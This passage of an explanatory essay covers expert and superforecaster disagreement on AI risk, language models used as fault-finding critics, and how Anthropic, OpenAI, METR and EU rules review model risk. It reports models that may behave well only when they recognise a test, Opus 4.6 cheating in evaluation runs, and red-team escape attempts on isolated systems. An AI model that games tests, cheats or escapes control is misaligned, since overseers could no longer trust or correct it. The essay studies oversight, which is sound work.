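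As in the tournament, the concerned participants' median fell, and the other side's arguments may not have been the reason. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. To see whether the two sides expected different things to happen soon, the researchers had participants look for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected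 the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

That is a small change for such an alarming discovery. The sceptics said such a discovery would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. If it didn't happen, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%. The concerned group would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without such a finding. A developer could use the same calculation before paying for a test. If its staff say neither result would change their estimates much, the test won't settle their disagreement, although it may still find a fault worth fixing.

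The two groups' headline forecasts differed, but they gave similar forecasts on some other questions. The sceptics thought there was a 90% chance that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the concerned group put it at 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse over the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

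The two groups disagreed about how soon such things could happen. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group began with the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

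Public debates divide in a similar way. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values. Evidence can in principle settle such disagreements, but most of it won't be available for decades.

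People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on what to do. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. Hadshar and colleagues asked the tournament's experts and superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, and both groups gave AI the largest share. A developer's staff can also agree on a release without agreeing on its risk, if all their estimates are below the limit.

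### Who was right about AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the 38 questions were about AI systems' performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Both groups underestimated progress on these tests, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

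| Result | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

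The experts were clearly closer on these questions, but the four results are not independent, because general improvement in language models contributed to all of them. Anyone who expected fast progress, for any reason, would have done well on all four. The Olympiad result also depended partly on that year's problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, points out in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any it had solved.

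In climate technology, the experts' greater optimism about progress made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. AI experts also expected more change than superforecasters did, but in AI this made them more accurate. This pattern looks more like the result of a general tendency to expect change than of an ability to tell fast-moving technologies from slow ones.

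Across all the resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of many participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a developer should try extending its own past incident rates before paying experts to debate future incidents.

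Forecasters sometimes predict AI progress accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with that year's results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The forecast for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, was also nearly right. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, they predicted 62% and the result was 82%. Forecasting one year ahead is probably easier than forecasting three, but the OSWorld and Cybench forecasts were again too low.

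The institute's more recent work suggests that experts may be underestimating AI's progress at forecasting too. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares the two. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Superforecasters gave the earliest date, 2028, although in the tournament they had expected slower progress than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models' accuracy is already statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters in 2024. None of the forecasts has failed yet, because they were about when AI would beat superforecasters rather than match them, but 2030 now looks late.

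### Why fast progress doesn't settle the argument about harm

The more worried group also made more accurate forecasts of AI progress, but the tournament's records don't support trusting its estimates of harm for that reason. The institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. Experts as a group were better at forecasting AI benchmarks and more worried about AI, but the participants with the best overall short-term scores were neither more nor less worried than the rest.

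Test results are much better evidence of how likely advanced AI is to arrive than of how likely it is to cause harm if it does. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or would transform the world as much as if it could. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. A superforecaster who had been wrong about AI progress should therefore raise her estimate of the risk, perhaps to several times its previous level. But even if both groups became certain that such AI was coming, the experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters'.

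This was even clearer in the adversarial collaboration, whose two groups gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100 but differed by a factor of more than 150 in their estimates of catastrophe. The arrival of powerful AI would therefore give an observer hardly any reason to trust one group's forecasts over the other's.

Progress can also change how people respond to danger. Some concerned participants became less worried after GPT-4 came out. They had seen evidence of rapid progress, but the public reaction reassured them. Similarly, a developer that finds its new model far more capable than expected might add a second filter and release it to fewer customers. A forecaster who underestimated the model's capability could then still overestimate the number of incidents.

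### Counting rare events

Even waiting until 2100 may not show which group was right. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a 99.88% chance that no catastrophe would happen by then, and the concerned group gave 80%. If no catastrophe happens, someone who now trusts the two groups equally should trust the sceptics slightly more, at about 56% to 44%. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the concerned group, but there might be nobody left to score the forecasts.

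People also find it hard to put numbers on small probabilities. In a survey connected with the tournament, members of the public gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed the same people the probabilities of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest one left, perhaps meaning only that the risk was very small. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute had not yet tried this with experts or superforecasters, whose numbers might change less.

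Incidents at an AI developer are more likely than extinction, and the developer can count them. Suppose its analyst believes that 1% of releases like the next one cause a serious incident, and a more pessimistic colleague believes the rate is 3%. They would learn little about who is right from ten releases without a serious incident, because the chance of that is 90% if the analyst is right and 74% if the colleague is.

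Across 250 releases, the developer should expect an average of 2.5 incidents if the true rate is 1% and 7.5 if it is 3%. It could decide in advance to reject the 1% figure if it counts six or more. It would then reject that figure about 4% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and about 76% of the time if it is 3%. Researchers commonly design a test to give a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and to detect a real difference at least 80% of the time. Meeting that standard takes about 240 releases by the usual approximation and about 260 by an exact calculation, so 250 is a fair guide. To tell 0.01% from 0.03% with the same confidence, the developer would need about 25,000 releases.

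These figures assume that the releases are comparable and that one incident doesn't make another more likely. A developer that releases four models a year would need more than 60 years to reach 250, and its last model would have little in common with its first. If it counted each customer's installation as a separate deployment, it might reach 250 within months. But installations that share a faulty filter aren't independent, so they would provide much less evidence than 250 separate models.

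## Language models assigned to find fault

A developer may wait years to learn whether a pessimistic colleague improves its forecasts, because releases and serious incidents are rare. Language models are easier to test. Researchers can have a model assess 100 pieces of code twice, once with an ordinary instruction and once with an instruction to find faults, then run automated tests to see which assessments were right. Some researchers have also made a model the devil's advocate in a human group, so that nobody has to risk their career by taking the role.

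### An instruction to find bugs

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to software projects. Three models (GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) each wrote a patch, or proposed change to the code, for every task. A reviewer built on the same model then read the patch and the project's files and, without being able to run the tests, estimated the probability that the patch was correct. The ordinary instruction asked the reviewer whether the patch was correct, while the bug-finding instruction told it to look for problems before giving a probability.

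| Model and instruction | Average forecast of success | Actual success | Calibration error (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Ranking (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, ordinary | 73% | 35% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| GPT, bug-finding | 61% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 77% | 22% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Gemini, bug-finding | 62% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
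| Claude, ordinary | 61% | 27% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Claude, bug-finding | 47% | 27% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The researchers calculated the calibration error by grouping similar forecasts, measuring the gap between the average forecast and the share of successes in each group, and averaging the gaps. The ranking column measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen good patch received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen bad one.

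All three models were badly overconfident, but less so when instructed to find bugs. With the ordinary instruction, reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success. The bug-finding instruction reduced that share to 45%. One of the failed patches was a one-line change meant to add an extra identifier to a library's search results. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. For another failed patch, the forecast fell only from 92% to 85%.

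Even the improved forecasts were poor. Predicting 50% for every patch would have given a Brier score of 0.25, better than any row in the table. Predicting 35% every time, which requires knowing only GPT's success rate, would have scored 0.23.

### Lower forecasts or better information

Most of the patches failed, so almost anything that lowered the forecasts would have improved calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked whether the instruction lowered forecasts more for bad patches than for good ones. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the instruction made it more pessimistic without making it better at telling them apart. Claude's fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. A useful critic would produce this pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini).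 With only 27 good patches from Claude and 22 from Gemini, a real effect could easily have gone undetected, or an apparent one could have arisen by chance.

A developer with a record of similar reviews could skip the critic and subtract the model's average overconfidence from every forecast. This lowers the Brier score by the square of the amount subtracted. GPT's ordinary forecasts would improve from 0.40 to about 0.25, Claude's from 0.36 to 0.24 and Gemini's from 0.65 to 0.35. All three scores are better than those achieved with the bug-finding instruction. Correcting the bug-finding forecasts in the same way would give GPT and Gemini practically the same scores as correcting their ordinary forecasts. Claude's score would improve slightly further, to about 0.22, and that small gain is the only sign in the Brier scores that bug-finding added information.

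Kaddour and colleagues also tried Platt scaling on GPT, a more flexible correction that fits a smooth curve relating stated probabilities to how often the patches succeeded. It reduced the calibration error of the ordinary forecasts from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-finding. They don't report testing the curve on tasks they hadn't used to fit it, so 0.01 is probably too low. A low calibration error is also easy to achieve, since saying 35% every time would give an error of zero, and the curve leaves discrimination unchanged.

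A bug-finding review cost $0.52 per patch and took 23 steps, while an ordinary one cost $0.23 and took 13. For GPT, the bug-finding review provided nothing that a correction would not have supplied. For Claude, it may have provided some information, but this could have come from the extra work rather than the instruction to find fault. To separate the two, researchers would have to give the ordinary reviewer the same number of steps.

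The models also forecast their success before writing any code. These early forecasts ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary reviews did (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude), but the differences were not significant. A plausible patch may reassure a reviewer too much. For a task involving a web browser's dark mode, one early forecast put the chance of success at 45%, because the patch would need the exact name of a setting in another program. After reading the finished patch, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. A developer could ask for a risk estimate before anyone reads the product team's case for release.

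More cautious forecasts did not always give better rankings. When the researchers took the lower of the early and later forecasts, GPT's calibration error fell to 0.32, almost as low as with bug-finding. Taking the higher gave worse calibration but the best ranking for both GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65). When Claude assessed unfinished work, its average forecast of success fell steadily from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the actual success rate of 27%. The forecast fell slightly more on the tasks that went on to succeed.

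### How far the coding results carry over

A failed patch is very different from harm to users. Failed patches are also much more common, which gave a pessimistic reviewer an advantage here that it might not have when forecasting rare incidents.

The direction of a model's errors depends on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models, like people, become more overconfident as questions get harder, and SWE-bench Pro was hard for all three models. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite problem in forecasts of world events, where models' probabilities stayed too close to 50%. Platt scaling moved them away from 50%, turning 60% into about 67%, and improved the average Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. The same correction would lower an estimated 10% risk of an incident to about 2%, so a developer should base any correction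 on its own record of the same kind of forecast.

In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken, so the tests may have rejected some correct patches. In the most extreme case, 30 of the 100 tasks would be broken and the tests would have wrongly rejected every patch for them. The true success rates would then be 65% for GPT, 57% for Claude and 52% for Gemini. The ordinary reviewers would still be overconfident, but the bug-finding reviewers built on GPT and Claude would be too cautious. Wrongly rejected patches would also make a reviewer that recognised good work look worse at ranking than it was. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the reviewers a developer would use today.

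The experiment also didn't account for the harm of blocking good work. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) had language models run a simulated company through fifty years of technological change. In one of the four runs, a separate red team set strict conditions for going ahead, and the company never built a product. Yet that run received the highest marks for its historical decisions. The runs were uncontrolled and differed in several ways, so they only suggest that a strong critic can lead to inaction and that a badly designed score can reward it.

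### Critics built on the same model

The reviewers in the coding experiment were built on the models that had written the patches, and may have shared their blind spots. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) compared mixed groups of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with groups of three copies of one of these models. The three models in a group separately forecast yes-or-no questions, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. The 202 questions came from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Nobody told any model to disagree.

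The researchers scored each group's median forecast with the logarithmic score, for which lower is better.

| Group | Before reading the others | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

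Only groups of different models with the same information improved significantly, and only by about 4%. The researchers did not adjust for running four such tests, and a standard adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125. The lack of improvement among copies of the same model is also uncertain, because the paper reports 606 such groups in each condition but its statistics fit about 202. A small benefit would be easier to miss with the lower number.

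The groups of different models were already ahead before they read each other's forecasts, by 0.024 with the same information and 0.042 with different information. A developer could therefore gain at least as much by taking the median forecast of three different models as by having them discuss the question. *FutureSim* (2026) gives weak evidence that copies of a model can help one another too. Copies of one DeepSeek model forecast slightly better when run together than when run alone. But the copies run together seem to have been ahead before they saw any shared forecasts, perhaps because the researchers had told them they were competing.

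A critic built on the same model can still help if it does work that the first review left out, as in the library search example. But if the model doesn't recognise a weakness in a safety filter, a copy may also miss it, however firmly the developer tells the copy to find fault. The developer would then get a more pessimistic forecast without learning about the weakness.

Using another company's model doesn't guarantee an independent assessment. In a small test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches. GPT gave Gemini's patches an average 51% chance of success and its own 74%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Neither model ranked the other's patches more accurately than its own. On the full set of tasks, the three models' early forecasts agreed on success or failure 87% of the time, but were correct in only 13% of those cases.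 When the models were instructed to look for bugs, their forecasts agreed 44% of the time and were correct in 38% of those cases. Part of that improvement may come from lower forecasts overall, since most patches failed.

A model critic may help more by finding new evidence than by rereading existing forecasts. Alur and colleagues gave a supervising model ten forecasts for each question. When it made its own forecast after only rereading them, its Brier score was 0.117, worse than the 0.114 from simply averaging them. The researchers noticed that such supervisors gave too much weight to outlying opinions. When the model identified the points of disagreement and searched for information to settle them, its score improved to 0.1125. The gain is small, but it suggests that a model critic could be more useful if it ran further tests on the new release instead of only rereading the risk assessment.

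The developer should also be careful with any probability that a model gives while arguing a side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the models put their own chances of winning at about 73% on average, although two opponents' chances should average 50%. A separate model that hasn't taken a side could read the critic's argument and make the forecast.

### Model critics in human groups

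Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested GPT-3.5 as a critic in a real kind of risk assessment. After seeing a flawed statistical model's predictions, 120 groups of two or three people each predicted whether eight criminal defendants, whose later records were known to the researchers, would reoffend within two years. GPT-3.5 argued against the model's prediction in some groups and against the group's majority in others. It either asked questions only at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

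Accuracy rose significantly only when the critic argued against the statistical model and took part throughout (p = 0.047). Because the study tested four versions of the critic, a result this close to the usual 5% threshold may be due to chance. The critic helped mainly with defendants similar to those in the statistical model's training data, whereas a developer most needs help with unfamiliar cases. The most accurate groups gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings, so a developer can't judge a critic by asking staff whether it helped.

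An automatic objection can be worse than ordinary advice. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, had 140 people sort short news items into three categories with help from a text classifier. In the devil's advocate version, the program showed evidence against each person's first answer, even when its own answer was the same. People did better than with this version when a 90% accurate classifier recommended an answer, or when a 65% accurate one showed evidence for and against every category. Because the program objected to every first answer, the fact that it objected gave people no information, as with a human advocate who objects to every release.

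More recent experiments let newer models decide when to step in. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile hiring problem, with some of the facts divided among the members. GPT-5 followed the discussion in two thirds of the groups without knowing which candidate was best. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. With the model, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

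Groups with the model were much more accurate, but the result doesn't show that devil's advocacy caused the gain, because the model could also give them summaries and prompts. Testing that would require a comparison group that received only summaries and prompts. Each member's facts also pointed to a different candidate, so the groups already had the disagreement that a devil's advocate is meant to create. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may have come from persuading the third member when the other two were already right.

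Other studies have looked mainly at how people feel about a model critic. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" who disagreed with them. Counterarguments from a model improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. In another version, the model also passed on the junior's objections as if they were its own. Juniors then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The study focused on people's experience rather than on whether they decided correctly. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior said that a model acting as devil's advocate made them feel less alone, but the effect on decisions was subtle.

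None of these group experiments tested whether a critic made people's probability estimates more accurate. A developer could test this on common kinds of misbehaviour, whose rates it can measure soon after release. Its staff would forecast each rate, discuss a randomly chosen half with a model critic and the other half without one, and then forecast again. Comparing both sets of forecasts with the measured rates would show whether the critic had improved the forecasts or only raised them.

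## How AI developers and regulators use critics and scenarios

AI companies already use critics and scenarios when they justify a decision to train or release a model. By December 2026 some of them had published detailed accounts of possible harms and named the people who had checked their reasoning. But these companies often stated their conclusions in phrases such as "very low", which nobody can score for accuracy.

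### Scenarios in the European code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks every company that signs it to identify the large-scale risks its model poses and develop scenarios for each one. The code is a voluntary way for companies to meet their legal obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the company then commits to gathering general information about each risk, testing the model, and modelling and estimating the risk. The modelling should help the company design its tests, and monitoring after release should feed back into the analysis, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

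The code requires scenarios to lead to an estimate of risk, whereas scenario planners can stop once they know how a plan would work in each future. The developer in the earlier examples might write a scenario about email fraud, realise that nobody has tested the filter in Portuguese, run the test and then estimate the risk. But the code accepts a word such as "moderate" as an estimate, so the developer could do all this without producing a forecast that can be scored.

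The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model. A company can avoid this if it shows its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators' results, like a red team's, cover only part of the risk estimate because they don't show how many criminals will try to misuse the model.

### Turning a scenario into a number

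In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which describes how to turn scenarios into numerical risk estimates. They developed the method for cyberattacks and hope to extend it to the other risks the code covers, such as biological weapons.

They begin by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their example categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that have happened before or that AI is likely to affect most. They then break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps an attacker must complete, and the damage if an attempt succeeds.

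Next they estimate what each number would be without AI, using past attacks, incident reports and historical frequencies. To find out how much AI adds, they choose a benchmark and ask experts to imagine a model that can solve the benchmark's tasks only up to a certain difficulty. The experts estimate the probability that a criminal group with that model would complete a given step, and repeat this for about five levels of difficulty. Finally, a computer draws values from the experts' ranges many times and combines them into a range for the total risk.

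For the developer's new model, a simple version of the calculation might look like this.

| Email fraud in one year | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that try | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group | 4 | 6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Loss from each success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| **Expected loss** | **$2.0 million** | **$7.2 million** |

The model adds $5.2 million to the expected loss. None of the four numbers rises by more than 60%, but multiplied together they make the loss 3.6 times as large. Small biases compound in the same way. A critic who sets each number in the right-hand column 20% too high would estimate the loss at about $15 million, and an optimist who sets each 20% too low would estimate it at about $3 million.

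Starting from past cases limits this problem because the developer can check the left-hand column against records of fraud. The right-hand column depends on judgment, so Murray and colleagues ask experts for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and then their confidence that the range contains the truth. The experts answer alone, discuss the results, and answer again without having to agree.

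Completing one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also tried a language model, which answered in the roles of five cybersecurity specialists. Its answers closely followed the trends and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. But its answers were more sceptical than the human experts' about how much an AI system that had mastered one hacking benchmark would help criminals, so a developer that relied on the language model might get lower estimates of harm.

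Other features of the method tend to make the estimate too low. For simplicity, the calculation gives no probability to routes nobody has listed, the same omission that misled mechanics judging why a car wouldn't start. It also doesn't account for more criminals trying when attempts are more likely to succeed. The researchers expect it to underestimate risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling those separately.

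### Three false estimates

Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would notice false probabilities. They gave a cybersecurity specialist a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. They told him that some values might be false, but not which ones.

| Step in the attack | Team's own estimate | False estimate | Expert's response |
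|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' software | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

He objected to all three, and the researchers concluded that each time his view was closer to their original estimate than to the false one. This is clear for the first and last steps. For the middle step, he called 90% "a little high" but gave no number. He might have had 85% in mind, which is closer to the false figure.

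The expert knew he was looking for mistakes, unlike a reviewer of an ordinary risk assessment. The researchers report only his comments on the three altered estimates, not how often he objected to the other nine. That matters because if he had objected to six of the twelve at random, he would have caught all three about 9% of the time. Even a perfect result would show only that he agreed with the team, which described its own sources for these steps as weak.

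A better check would compare the estimates with events. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before experiments in which people attempt cyber tasks with and without AI. One of their models predicts a large increase in one kind of extortion attack once AI systems master a certain benchmark. Security companies could see whether that happens, but the cause of any increase would be hard to identify because attackers, defenders and AI systems are all changing at once.

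### Who reviews Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invites criticism of its own risk assessments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Anthropic's models might take harmful actions on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. They called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic had its Alignment Stress-Testing team and an outside organization, METR, review the report (Anthropic, 2025). Both could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR agreed with the risk rating in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

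METR also accepted a rating of "very low but not negligible" for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, but disputed much of the evidence. One of the two main objections in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was that Anthropic had tested the model in artificial situations, where a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. METR also listed misbehaviour seen in other testing, some of which Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did, although it hadn't checked both models in the same way.

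The other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could *not* do and relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees. METR wanted more predictions that could turn out wrong, such as which long tasks the model could complete.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. In one of the significant objections, METR had asked Anthropic to state more clearly, and if possible in testable terms, what abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR still thought the revised report contained too few falsifiable predictions.

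In May 2026, METR revisited the employee survey in its review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk that AI could take over research and development. The survey had asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three employees said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold. But METR (2026) pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

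The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people would all have chosen it whether they thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR removed its objection to the miscounted answer because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It relied partly on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A reviewer who has to decide before a release doesn't have evidence from public use.

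These reviews led Anthropic to change its evidence and explanations, while METR kept agreeing with the ratings. The ratings may have been right and only the arguments for them weak. But METR's agreement can't show how accurate the ratings were, just as agreement between a group and a devil's advocate can't show whether they are right.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

Companies in other industries must often make a "safety case", which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Aerospace and nuclear companies have long used safety cases, but the paper finds significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have adapted the idea.

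On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the most advanced, or frontier, models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents full safety cases as a goal, because AI systems may behave in new ways at each level of ability. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

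In another OpenAI proposal from that month, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the proposed requirements include independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment. An independent assessor can run tests or try to refute the company's argument. A safety case needs someone to try to refute it, because the developer's own staff write it and, without a challenger, the developer's managers would again be relying on expert advice alone.

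A challenger could concentrate on the weakest claims. If the developer's safety case depends on ten independent claims, each 99% certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90%. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, the developer would need to be 99.9% sure of each claim. Murray and colleagues call this a known difficulty, and add that assuming independence can be a mistake, as it was with the two filters that missed the same requests.

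By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and from there to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI also has its strongest models continuously try to break out of the isolated systems where it trains and tests AI. Outside assessors have tested some of its models, and OpenAI sometimes asks them to review its methods too.

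### Critics, sceptics and auditors

Companies tend to call all these people reviewers, but earlier experiments suggest that a critic's sincerity matters. An auditor, unlike a critic, has no side to argue. METR, for example, rates each claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement.

| Reviewer | Task | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team | Reviews risk reports from inside the company | Assigned critic |
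| METR, reviewing Anthropic's reports | Checks whether the evidence supports the claims | Neutral auditor, subject to a veto |
| Five survey respondents at Anthropic | At first gave answers that implied a higher risk | Sincere sceptics, if they understood the question |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board committee | May review or oversee safety decisions | Auditors within the organisation |
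| OpenAI's models attacking its isolated systems | Try to escape | Assigned critics playing an adversary |
| Outside evaluators under the European code | Test models | Neutral auditors |

The labels describe roles, so they may not match what people think. A member of the Stress-Testing team may sincerely believe that a rating is too low, and her objection would then deserve more weight than an assigned one.

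Anthropic's power to veto publication of both 2026 reviews is a larger problem. It didn't use the veto, and METR rephrased only one minor point, in the March review, to protect confidential information. Still, if companies can block the harshest reviews, the published ones will look too favourable as a group. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, since people would notice if it never appeared.

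METR had more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and assesses the risk that AI agents might act against the companies using them. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also made its own assessment instead of checking a company's argument, so it could choose which risks to look at.

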